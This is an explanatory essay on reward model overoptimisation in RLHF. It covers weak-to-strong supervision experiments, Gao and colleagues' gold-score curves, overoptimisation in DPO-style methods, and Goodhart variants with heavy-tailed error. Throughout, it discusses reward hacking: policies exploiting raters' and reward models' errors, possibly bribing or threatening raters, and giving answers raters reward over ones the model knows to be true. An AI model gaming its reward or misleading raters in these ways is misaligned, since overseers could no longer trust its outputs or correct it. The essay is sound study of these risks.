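The optimistic side also argued that the robot hand is a poor guide to language models, because the hand learned everything from the reward, whereas a language model gets most of its abilities from predicting human text and changes only a little when it is then trained on ratings. The KL penalty discourages larger changes. Bribing or threatening a rater would be a large departure from the starting policy. Assistants such as GPT-4 did neither, although GPT-4 could list bribery as a strategy when asked.

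Pessimists replied that a policy can exploit raters even if its KL divergence from the starting policy is small. The penalty is severe only for outputs that the starting policy would almost never produce, and internet text is full of promises, threats and misleading claims. If the starting policy uses some trick in one answer out of 1,000, a policy that always uses it can have a KL of only log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, which is less than half that of the final policies in the Reddit summarisation project. So the penalty limits how much more common a rare behaviour can become, whether or not that behaviour is harmful.

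Defenders of item 20 also said to look for errors that nobody notices, which are more effective than bribes and threats because raters know that a chatbot can't carry those out. Raters may share a false belief, fail to check citations, or prefer advice whose harms appear only years later. A model could have learned the truth from its training text and still learn to give the answer that raters reward.

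Consistent rater errors are hard to study because many experiments also use human ratings to measure success. Stiennon and colleagues could show that too much optimisation made summaries worse in the raters' opinion, but they could not show where the raters were wrong. Finding those errors requires a final test that is more reliable than the training labels.

### Weak models as stand-ins for human raters

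Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran an experiment of this kind at OpenAI. They wanted to know whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves, and used a small model in place of the people. The experiment had three steps:

1. Train a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels, and record its predictions on new examples.
2. Train a larger model, the student, on those predictions, including the wrong ones.
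3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct labels to show what it can achieve.

The result is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (large model trained on correct labels − supervisor).

If the supervisor is 60% accurate and the large model trained on correct labels is 90% accurate, a student that is 75% accurate has recovered half the gap between them. A student that copied the supervisor perfectly would also be 60% accurate, so it would recover none of the gap.

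The study tested models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of ten million. The tests covered 22 language classification tasks, chess puzzles, and the human comparisons that OpenAI used to train reward models for ChatGPT.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Language tasks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students |
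| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some pairs of similar size |
| ChatGPT reward modelling | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% |

In Burns and colleagues' experiment, students nearly always did better than their supervisors, so they did not copy every error. But the result was weakest for reward models, the case most relevant to the dispute. Burns and colleagues also measured only accuracy, and left training a policy against the resulting reward models to future work.

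The simple change that helped most on language tasks was an extra loss term that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. It did not help on every task, and it made results slightly worse for small students. For reward models, first training the student to predict the text of the compared answers, without showing it which one people preferred, raised the share recovered by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points.

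Methods designed for random label noise did not help. A loss function that tolerates noisy labels gave no improvement over the standard one. Adding random errors to the supervisor's labels made them harder for the student to copy, especially early in training, but did not make the final student more accurate. We would expect these results if the main problem is the pattern of the errors rather than their number.

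### How often students copied errors

With unlimited data, a student that fits its labels perfectly would copy its supervisor perfectly, including its mistakes. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this even with limited data. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy on correct labels often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. The student had not yet seen any example twice, so it was probably learning to predict the supervisor's mistakes rather than memorising individual labels.

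Stopping training at the best moment raised the share recovered by about 5 percentage points for reward models and 15 for language tasks. But finding that moment required correct labels, which developers would lack when supervising a model on questions they can't judge. One commenter on Davis's dialogue thought careful early stopping could usually keep performance from getting worse as models grow, perhaps by choosing the stopping point on similar tasks with reliable labels. Performance might still level off, because training would have to stop before the student had learned all it could. The outcome depends on whether a model learns the task faster than it learns the errors.

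Agreement between student and supervisor is more direct evidence that the student copies the supervisor's errors. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 80% of the time, both must give the same wrong answer on at least 10% of questions. Burns and colleagues found that agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy on all three kinds of task.

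A commenter defending item 20 tried to calculate how much of the students' error came from copying. The commenter estimated from the graphs for language tasks that the supervisor was right roughly 60% of the time. The student agreed with the supervisor about 90% of the time when the supervisor was right and about 70% of the time when it was wrong, though the 70% is a middle value from a wide range.

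| Supervisor's answer | Share of questions | Student is wrong on | Contribution to student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60% | 10% of these | 6 points |
| Wrong | 40% | 70% of these | 28 points |

On these figures, the student is wrong 34% of the time, and the commenter attributed 28 of those 34 percentage points to the student learning the supervisor's errors.

Another commenter objected that some of those 28 points would remain even if the student had never seen a wrong label. Some questions are hard for both models, and models of the same family may have similar weaknesses. When student and supervisor are the same size, they make very similar predictions even if both learn from correct labels. The agreement graphs don't show how often the large model makes the same errors as the supervisor after training on correct labels, and that baseline is needed to find out how much is copying.

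The objection is sound, but the effect could still be large. Suppose the large model would be 90% accurate after training on correct labels. The supervisor's labels would then account for 24 of the student's 34 points of error. The student would have recovered 20% of the gap, close to the 25% that Burns and colleagues reported for the smallest supervisor and largest student. The 24 points include any harm from a weaker training signal, so we still don't know how many the student lost by copying specific errors.

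### Whether larger models copy less

Larger students agreed less with their supervisors' mistakes, even though training rewarded them for agreeing. Critics of item 20 took this as evidence that more capable models learn to ignore a supervisor's errors. Part of the trend arises simply because larger models make fewer mistakes of their own, so fewer match the supervisor's by coincidence. Still, if greater capacity always led to more copying, larger students would be expected to agree more with those mistakes.

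Burns and colleagues warned that their result may not carry over to human raters. Their student models had learned from human text, so there was no particular reason to expect them to be good at predicting a small model's mistakes. Future models trained on human text will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, so they may copy human errors more easily. The students had also seen examples of people doing many of the test tasks well during pretraining, which may have made the correct answers easier to elicit.

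"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" tested whether a stronger model can learn from a weaker one's labels on a task it has never seen anyone perform. The stronger model had learned from pictures without any labels. Its supervisor, an older network called AlexNet, was 56.6% accurate on ImageNet. The stronger model reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones, so it recovered 41.5% of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and its own best. Weak supervision can therefore work on such a task, at least in image classification.

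An appendix to the paper reports tests of the first concern, in which students were given different kinds of artificial errors. Students generalised better when the errors were hard for them to imitate. When the errors were easy to imitate, the confidence term could still help. A commenter who had criticised the 28-point estimate considered this appendix the strongest reason to doubt that the optimistic results apply to human feedback. In the two-deck example too, a pattern does no harm until the learner can detect it.

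A network that learns to copy its supervisor's errors can still represent the correct concept internally. Burns and colleagues trained students on weak labels, then used correct labels to fit a simple linear classifier to the students' internal activations. The classifier was 78% accurate on average, compared with 72% when fitted to the original model's activations and 82% for full training on correct labels. Training on flawed labels had made the right answer easier to read from the network, even where the network's own output was wrong, although reading it still required correct labels. Christiano's two systems may therefore coexist in one model, with the training labels determining which controls the output.

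### Later work on weak supervision

Wu and Sahai (2025) later proved, in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, that a student classifier can in principle do better than its weak teacher. Their proof covers a simplified setting in which the classifier has more adjustable parameters than the data require. Benign overfitting means that a model fits its training labels, errors included, and still predicts well on new inputs. The proof cannot establish that human raters' errors have the form necessary for this improvement.

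A forum post from late 2025, also called *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, gives an intuitive explanation. Suppose a teacher behaves well in 90% of its examples and badly in 10%. A student needs a rule that produces this mixture to imitate the teacher exactly. If it can represent only "behave well" and "behave badly", the first fits the data better, so the student learns to behave well all the time. The post adds that this explanation probably understates the role of the training algorithm. The explanation also fails if the student can tell when the bad 10% will occur, because a rule that predicts both the good and the bad examples then fits best. Ghafouri and colleagues found in 2026 that raters' inconsistencies lean in particular directions, which suggests that some human errors are predictable.

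### Errors on an unknown fraction of questions

Both sides of the dispute make assumptions about the pattern of human errors. A more cautious assumption is that raters are wrong on some small fraction of questions, written ε, and that nobody knows which ones, so they may be the questions where a mistake does the most damage. For example, code reviewers might catch every flaw except one rare kind they don't know about. Their overall error rate would be tiny, but they would approve the code whenever that flaw appeared. A model that learned to avoid only the flaws reviewers can see would get a perfect score.

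Collecting more labels from the same reviewers shows more precisely what they would say, but not which labelling rule is correct. Any rule that disagrees with them on at most a fraction ε of questions could be the correct one, and two such rules can disagree with each other on up to a fraction 2ε of questions.

A model that copies the raters perfectly is wrong on only a fraction ε of ordinary questions when nothing is optimised against it. Optimisation can increase that fraction. If no answer becomes more than k times as likely as it was under the starting policy, the chance of returning an answer that raters would misjudge is at most kε. For best-of-n sampling, k is at most n. The earlier example, in which a flaw in one summary in 10,000 affected about 10% of best-of-1,000 outputs, came close to this limit. Reinforcement learning with a weak penalty can make some answers thousands of times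 more likely, which makes the bound too loose to be useful.

These are worst cases. The model may not copy the raters' errors, and the misjudged answers may not get the highest scores. But a low average error rate alone cannot rule out the worst case. The bound on frequency also does not limit the harm, since one misjudged answer could matter more than thousands of correct ones.

Better judges can estimate the error rate ε by rechecking a random sample. If the true rate is 0.1%, they need to recheck about 3,000 questions for a 95% chance of finding at least one error. They will still miss any error they share with the original raters.

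Developers could also train only on questions that raters can judge reliably and hope the model applies the right rule to harder ones. Burns and colleagues tried this with chess puzzles, with correct answers as the training labels. Models trained only on easy puzzles improved on average and often solved puzzles somewhat harder than those in training. On the hardest puzzles, they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse.

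## How true quality rises and then falls as the score is pushed up

In the Reddit summarisation project, Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against one reward model, each with a different KL penalty, and asked raters to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation, under a strong penalty, improved the summaries. With further optimisation, the share that raters preferred fell short of the reward model's prediction, and then declined while the predicted share kept rising.

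OpenAI found that summary quality, as judged by raters, peaked when the reward model's score reached about the 99th percentile of scores for human-written summaries. A policy that pushed the score further was moving into a range with few human-written examples.

The over-optimised summary of the gymnastics post comes from beyond that point. It keeps the poster's age, hobby and hesitation, but it adds "logistics reasons" he never gave and damage to his academic progress, misspells several words and ends with a plea to change a "policy" that the post doesn't mention. Many good summaries of advice posts contain a conflict, its consequences and a request for help, and this one has crude versions of all three. In the same project, adding "What should I do?" to a summary often raised its score, so the closing plea may have raised this one's too, though nobody tested that.

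ROUGE, which is not a learned score, fails in the same way. When the team selected summaries for a high ROUGE score, quality peaked sooner and at a lower level than when it used the reward model.

Measuring such a curve with human raters is expensive. A researcher needs about 4,800 ratings of each policy to distinguish one that wins 61% of comparisons from one that wins 59%, and plotting a curve requires measuring many policies.

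### A large model in place of the raters

Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by replacing the raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model. OpenAI had trained it on human comparisons for InstructGPT, an early model that followed written instructions. The researchers use its score, which they call the gold score, as a stand-in for true quality.

The starting policy was a GPT-3 model, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, that had learned to imitate human-written answers. It produced pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model labelled 100,000 pairs. The team trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. They left out two smaller proxies that did little better than chance. They then optimised the policy against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling or PPO, and scored the answers with both the proxy and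 the gold model.

The labels always favoured the answer with the higher gold score, however small the difference. Such noise-free labels make a reward model overconfident, because the fitted score gap can grow without limit if every label for a pair favours the same answer. After the experiments, the team therefore rescaled each proxy's scores to match the gold model's confidence. Rescaling doesn't change the order of the answers, so best-of-n sampling still selects the same one. The team also shifted every scale so that the starting policy's average score was zero, and made one unit of gold score equal to one standard deviation.

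For one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a proxy with 12 million parameters selected these answers:

| n | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
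| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy score never falls as n grows, because the previous highest-scoring answer is still available in a larger sample. The gold score varies erratically with n on a single question, but its average over many questions follows a smooth curve that rises and then falls.

### Two formulas for the gold score

Gao and colleagues fitted a different formula to each method:

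best-of-n sampling: gold score = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For small changes, KL grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves like an ordinary distance. If a policy that picks between two words at 50–50 shifts to 60–40, the KL is 0.020 nats. Doubling the shift, to 70–30, gives 0.082 nats, about four times as much.

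The coefficient *a* sets how much quality the policy gains as it moves, and *b* sets how fast that gain shrinks. Both depend on the reward model and the optimisation method, so the value of *a* for best-of-n sampling can't be compared with its value for reinforcement learning.

Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying different curves, so the formulas need testing on new data. They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well.

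The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker. The researchers fitted its coefficients to the early part of each run and checked them against the rest, but they had chosen the form of the curve after looking at the existing data. The formula also cannot be right near the start, where its slope is infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) makes the slope finite, but the resulting formula predicted later results much less accurately. Replacing the logarithm with a power of d adds a third coefficient, and in the best fits the power was so small that the curve nearly matched the logarithmic one.

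No simple formula described the proxy score. It curved slightly at first and eventually grew roughly in proportion to d, and its shape did not show where the gold score began to fall. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, from an online course on RLHF, says the same pattern recurs in training runs, where the training reward keeps rising, making the run look healthy, while separate evaluations peak and then decline.

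### Where the curves peak

The peak is where the slope of the gold score is zero. For best-of-n sampling,

slope = a − 2b·d = 0, so d = a/(2b).

Substituting the peak's position, d = a/(2b), into the formula gives a maximum gold score of a²/(4b). (A figure caption in the paper gives the maximum score as a/(2b), but that is the peak's position.) The score returns to its starting level at d = a/b, which is twice the distance to the peak, or four times the KL at the peak.

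With invented coefficients a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 when d = 2, which is a KL of 4 nats. Best-of-n sampling reaches that KL at n of about 147.

| n | KL in nats | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

By n = 60,000 the policy has lost a third of its gain, and it would lose the rest at a KL of 16, or about 24 million samples. Any n from 30 to 1,000 achieves at least 95% of the maximum, so a developer using best-of-n sampling with this reward model could misjudge the best n by a factor of five and lose little quality.

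For reinforcement learning,

slope = a − b·log d − b = 0, so log d = a/b − 1 and d = exp(a/b − 1).

At the peak, a − b·log d equals b, so the gold score is b·d. The score returns to zero at d = exp(a/b), which is about 2.7 times the peak's distance from the start, or about 7.4 times its KL.

This peak depends exponentially on the ratio *a*/*b*, so a small change in *b* moves it a long way. With invented values of *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.4, the peak is at a KL of 20, where the gold score is 1.8. If a better reward model lowers *b* to 0.35, the peak moves to a KL of 41 and a gold score of 2.2. The same proportional change in *b* would raise the KL at the best-of-n peak by only about 30%.

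### Larger reward models and more comparisons

With the policy and the data held constant, larger proxies gave higher gold scores and could be optimised further before the gold score fell. For best-of-n sampling, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single value of *a* fitted every size, while *b* fell as the proxies grew. Gao and colleagues attribute *b* mostly to proxies failing on answers unlike their training data. Because the trends are smooth, a developer could estimate the peak for a large reward model from experiments on smaller ones, at least within this set-up.

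More data also helped, but the coefficients changed less regularly with the number of comparisons than with model size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. Above that, they all improved, and larger ones generally improved faster.

A small dataset also means few training steps, which could have explained the threshold. To check, the team trained proxies for four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons. A reward model that assigns 50–50 odds to every pair has a loss of log 2, or 0.693.

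| Training data | Loss on unseen comparisons |
|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.686 |
| 2,000 comparisons, four passes | 0.684 |
| 8,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.655 |

Four passes over 2,000 comparisons take as many steps as one pass over 8,000 but gave almost none of the benefit, and the gold score after optimisation did not improve at all. The proxies needed new comparisons. The threshold of 2,000 comparisons may not carry over to other settings. Larger proxies did not pass it much earlier than small ones, which contradicted other findings inside OpenAI, and the researchers acknowledged that this result could be an artefact of their set-up.

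They also suspected that a proxy's loss on unseen comparisons might be enough to predict how well it withstands optimisation. A small proxy trained on a lot of data would then do as well as a large one trained on little, if both had the same loss. They found only weak evidence for this. If the idea holds, it applies to proxies trained on the same kind of labels and facing the same policy. Low loss still would not guarantee that true quality keeps rising, since it peaked and then fell even with the better proxies.

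### Larger policies

Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not exploit the reward model's flaws sooner. Gold scores peaked at almost the same KL for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation. Results were similar whether the proxy had 12 million parameters or 3 billion.

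Gao and colleagues hypothesise that optimisation with a KL penalty only reweights the starting policy's answers by their scores. If so, a larger policy may better model how people write answers, while the reweighting, which exploits the reward model's flaws, stays the same. But they tested only two policy sizes, which is too few to establish a trend, and both policies were far smaller than today's. They also noted that their models weren't capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their formulas might not hold for models that were.

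### Why KL cannot compare two methods

Reinforcement learning uses more KL than best-of-n sampling because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced, so its changes accumulate. Without a penalty, its KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Best-of-n sampling only selects among answers that the starting policy already gives. At the same KL, it has therefore both improved and spoiled answers more than reinforcement learning has.

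Suppose the starting policy makes ten independent choices of style in each answer, such as whether to open with a greeting, and goes each way half the time. A policy that always makes each choice the same way has drifted by log 2, or 0.69 nats, per choice, and 6.9 nats in all. That is more drift than best-of-1,000 sampling produces, yet the answers may be no better or worse. Conversely, a small but well-aimed change can have a large effect on behaviour.

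The proxy score is a better scale than KL for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, because both methods optimise it. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning initially needed a higher proxy score to reach the same gold score, but its gold score peaked higher. So the larger KL of a policy trained with reinforcement learning does not show that it is more over-optimised.

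### A penalty that works like early stopping

In an experiment by Gao and colleagues, the KL penalty, the standard protection against overoptimisation, did not improve the best achievable gold score. They trained policies of 1.2 billion parameters with penalties of different strengths, against a proxy of the same size. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. A strong penalty made the policy settle at a low KL, where it had the same gold score as an unpenalised policy when it reached that KL. Training without a penalty and stopping sooner could have achieved the same result.

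At a given KL, policies trained with a penalty had higher proxy scores than those trained without one but the same gold scores, so the policies must have been different. The penalty probably discourages changes that don't raise the proxy score, so more of the KL comes from changes that do. In this experiment, the penalty widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores without improving quality, so the team set it to zero in all its other reinforcement learning runs.

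The researchers were less sure of this result than of the others because they had seen signs that it depends on the training settings. PPO also has a built-in limit that keeps each update close to the recent policy, which indirectly slows the drift from the starting policy. The researchers did not know why this limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty.

A large KL is not harmful in itself. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* shows a training run of the open model OLMo-2-7B that used no KL penalty and rewarded answers that passed a correctness check. Over about a million episodes, the reward climbed while the KL rose and then fluctuated, a pattern the lecture describes as healthy. Such a check leaves less room for the score to rise while quality falls, so it is less risky for the policy to move far from its start.

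### What a synthetic gold model cannot show

The gold model makes it practical to take thousands of measurements, but it is itself a reward model with flaws. In the riddle about holes and water, it scored the pothole above the correct answer, the sponge. Best-of-30,000 sampling got the highest gold score in the table, but a person would probably have put the peak at n = 10.

This design cannot detect errors that the gold model and the proxy share. All the reward models in the experiment used the GPT-3 architecture, and the proxies learned from the gold model's labels. If both overrate answers that sound authoritative, for example, optimisation will produce more of those answers and both scores will rise. A decline in quality would then be measured as an improvement, and the measured peak would come later than the true one. Gao and colleagues list such correlation between reward models as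 a reason the results might not transfer to real settings.

The gold model was trained on human comparisons of fairly ordinary answers, but it also has to score unusual ones, such as the answer that wins among 60,000. Its scores become less trustworthy as the policy moves further, and the policy has moved furthest in the declining part of the curve.

The experiment has no rater error, so it can't show a policy fooling its raters as the robot hand did. Real labels also contain random noise. The team tried drawing labels at random according to the gold model's confidence, but went back to clean labels because the random ones gave less steady results. The fitted coefficients therefore describe a proxy trained on better labels than people can supply.

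It is unknown whether human judgements would give the same formulas and coefficients. The rise and fall does not depend on the synthetic design, since human ratings of the Reddit summaries had shown it two years earlier. Gao and colleagues also saw similar-looking curves with WebGPT, though their paper gives no measurements.

### The same curve without a separate reward model

Overoptimisation can occur without a policy that searches for high scores from a fixed reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall in methods that have no such model and generate no new answers during training.

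DPO, the best known of these methods, uses the fact that the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each starting probability by exp(r/β), where r is the reward, and rescales. Taking logarithms gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + a constant that depends only on the prompt x.

Comparing two answers to the same prompt cancels the constant, so the score gap z between the preferred and rejected answers is β times the difference between their log ratios. DPO puts this gap into the usual Bradley–Terry loss and trains the policy directly. The policy thus serves as its own reward model, with the log ratio as an implicit score.

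Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 of the Reddit comparisons. They tried seven values of β, where a smaller value lets the policy move further, and three losses:

| Method | Loss for a score gap z |
|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + exp(−z)) |
| IPO | (z − 1)² |
| SLiC | 1 − z if z is below 1, otherwise 0 |

GPT-4 then compared each policy's summaries of 256 unseen posts with the summaries in the dataset. The policy's win rate replaced the gold score in this experiment.

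For all three methods, the win rate rose with KL and then fell. Policies with a loose constraint often did best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, and got worse as their KL kept rising. They had not yet seen any comparison twice, so memorising repeated examples can't explain the early decline. DPO and SLiC also showed a decline in a different setting, with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons.

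IPO moved less from the starting policy for the same β and degraded less. Its loss is lowest at a gap of 1 and penalises larger gaps, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens. But SLiC's loss also stops falling once the gap reaches 1, and SLiC performed much like DPO. IPO's advantage may therefore come from shrinking gaps that have grown too large.

The formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with a typical error half that of a quadratic curve in KL. A quadratic curve in d, which has the same shape as the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The data therefore support a win rate that rises and then falls as d increases, but they don't show which formula is right. With 256 posts, each win rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points from chance alone, which makes it hard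 to distinguish curves that differ only slightly.

Policy size mattered more than in the earlier experiment, where it made little difference to overoptimisation. The smallest model reached high KL values and deteriorated almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. The two findings are compatible because the earlier experiment kept the reward model the same size while the policy grew. In a direct method the policy is also the reward model, so a larger policy means a larger reward model, and larger reward models withstood more optimisation in both studies.

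### A length correction that did not help

Raters often prefer longer answers, and earlier work had found that DPO exaggerates this preference. Rafailov and colleagues tested whether exploiting it was the main cause of the decline by adding a length penalty to the loss for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The penalised policy won more often when the comparison controlled for length, but its win rate still rose and then fell as KL increased. The penalty may even have made the decline worse, and over part of the range the penalised policy did worse than the ordinary one.

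The team also found that length explained more of the variation in the implicit score for small models than for large ones, and more when the policy had to stay close to its starting point. The researchers suggest that a model with limited capacity, or limited freedom to change, relies more on simple features such as length. If length is discouraged, the model may rely on other simple features instead.

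A developer also could not have found the peak by watching ordinary training statistics. For DPO and SLiC, the policy's accuracy at predicting which answer people preferred had almost no relation to its win rate. For IPO the two were weakly related, but only because larger models did better on both, and the relation disappeared among models of the same size. Training loss did not predict win rate any better.

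### Why training on fixed answers can still go wrong

A direct method never scores new answers, so its failures need another explanation. Rafailov and colleagues point out that its loss depends only on the answers in the dataset, which are a tiny part of those a policy could write. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, all equally likely at the start. One rater prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and no rater sees the third. The loss is at its minimum whenever the first two answers have equal probability, so it is the same for a policy that gives them 50% each and one that gives them 1% each and the third answer 98%.

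The team looked for this effect in a toy problem small enough to list every possible output. A simple network made a sequence of three-way choices, and its only preference data was one comparison between two sequences. All three methods moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the comparison, and the preferred sequence could become less likely. The DPO results varied widely between runs, as expected from a loss with many equally good solutions.

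In the summarisation experiments, too, the preferred answers became less likely during training. Win rates rose at first as this happened, so some shift of probability towards answers outside the dataset seems to be part of how these methods improve a policy. Past a certain point, win rates fell as the shift continued.

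## Which shapes of error make score and quality come apart

Every proxy score U is the sum of true quality V and an error X, where X stands for whatever the reward model gets wrong:

U = V + X.

Selecting answers with a high U therefore selects partly for quality and partly for error. The balance depends on how the error is distributed and whether it is related to quality. Only some kinds of error can produce the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured.

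### Normal error and the regression formula

Suppose quality and error are independent, follow normal distributions and both average zero. An answer scores u. If its quality is v, its error must be u − v, so the relative probability of each v is

exp(−v² / 2Var(V)) × exp(−(u − v)² / 2Var(X)).

The first factor favours ordinary quality and the second favours small errors. Their product is again a normal curve in v, so its average lies at its peak, where v/Var(V) = (u − v)/Var(X). Solving for v gives

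expected quality = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

If the averages are not zero, u is the amount by which the score exceeds its average, and the formula gives the expected excess in quality. When quality and error have equal variances, a score 3 above its average predicts quality 1.5 above its average, and the other 1.5 is, on average, error.

With this kind of error, the score overstates the quality of the selected outputs, but more selection still improves them on average. Expected quality rises linearly with the score. Even if the error has nine times the variance of quality, each extra point of score raises expected quality by a tenth of a point. In the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n sampling, this kind of error would lower the coefficient of the rising term but leave no falling term, so the decline they measured must have another cause.

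*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents, considers this the easiest kind of error to deal with, because a developer can apply Bayes' rule by shrinking each score according to the formula. Shrinking improves selection only when some scores are more reliable than others. If all answers have the same error variance, it leaves their order unchanged. For example, if quality has variance 1, an answer that scores 3 with error variance 1 has an expected quality of 1.5, while one that scores 2 with error variance 0.25 has an expected quality of 1.6.

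### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) calls this effect regressional Goodhart and argues that it is unavoidable with any inexact measure. The paper distinguishes it from three other ways a measure can fail when optimised.

| Variant | How the proxy and the goal come apart | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting high scores also selects luck | A score of 3 predicts a quality of only 1.5 |
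| Extremal | Selection reaches cases where the usual relationship no longer holds | An instrument reads too low in winds beyond its design limit |
| Causal | An intervention changes the score without the usual change in the goal | A teacher raises students' grades without teaching them more |
| Adversarial | Someone with different goals exploits the measure | In a story about colonial India, people breed cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones |

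Heavy-tailed error is a severe form of the regressional variant, because selection still favours answers that scored well by luck. Errors on answers unlike the training data belong to the extremal variant. Features that the proxy omits can fall under either variant. Manheim and Garrabrant treat an omitted cause of the goal as extra noise if it behaves like the noise the designer expected, and as an extremal problem if it does not.

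The causal variant arises when the score rewards a feature that accompanies quality but doesn't produce it. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length, which may go with quality because informative answers tend to be long. Suppose length is the sum of informativeness and wordiness, which are independent and have equal variance. Best-of-n sampling that picks answers 3 units longer than average still gains 1.5 units of informativeness. A policy trained by reinforcement learning can instead learn to add 3 units of padding to every answer, which adds no information. Quality then stops improving, and it falls only if the padding itself does harm.

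### Heavy-tailed error

A distribution is heavy-tailed if P(X > x) falls more slowly than any exponential as x increases, meaning that exp(sx) × P(X > x) grows without limit for every s above zero. When the sum of two independent normal variables is very large, both are usually fairly large, whereas with heavy-tailed variables usually one is extreme and the other is ordinary. If a score is the sum of quality and independent error, and only the error is heavy-tailed, a very high score therefore gives almost no information about quality.

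A small change to the normal example shows the effect. Quality has a standard deviation of 1. The error also has a standard deviation of 1 for 999 answers in 1,000, but 10 for the remaining one. This mixture behaves like a heavy tail over the range in the table.

| Proxy score | Expected quality without the large errors | Expected quality with them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
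| 5 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 0.1 |

An answer that scores 4 is far more likely to be good than to have one of the rare large errors, but at a score of 8 a large error is far more likely. So independent error can make quality rise and then fall back towards the starting average, but not below it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, found the same contrast between normal errors, which weaken the link between score and goal, and power-law errors with a thicker tail than the goal's, which make the two negatively correlated among the top scores.

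Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a KL penalty cannot rule out this failure. Their argument constructs a policy with a very high average score and almost no KL divergence:

1. Choose a high threshold t. The starting policy rarely produces answers that score above it.
2. Raise the share of those answers to c/t, where c is the desired gain in average score, and leave the relative frequencies on each side of the threshold unchanged.
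3. Each of those answers scores more than t, so together they raise the average score by about c or more.
4. The KL divergence is about (c/t) × log[(c/t) / P(U > t)]. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the whole expression shrinks towards zero as t rises.

Because c can be any number, so can the average score. The proof also covers language models that build an answer token by token.

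Almost all answers stay as they were, so average quality barely changes. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* shows that if quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, selection with a KL of K can raise average quality by at most σ√(2K). The table below applies both results to a gain of c = 10. The power-law tail is P(U > t) = 1/t³, and the light, exponential tail is P(U > t) = exp(−t).

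| Threshold t | Share of answers above it after the change | KL with the power-law tail | Most that quality can gain in that case | KL with the exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 0.55σ | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 0.07σ | 10.0 |
| 10 million | 0.0001% | 0.000034 | 0.008σ | 10.0 |

Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", although the theorem shows only that quality doesn't improve, not that it gets worse. It also shows only that such policies exist. At a threshold of 100,000, the starting policy would produce a suitable answer once in 10¹⁵ attempts, so a training run that learns from its own samples would probably never find one. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the KL would both keep growing during training.

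### Light-tailed error

Light-tailed error does much less damage if it is independent of quality. Since U = V + X, the factor exp(U/β) by which the best penalised policy reweights each answer splits in two:

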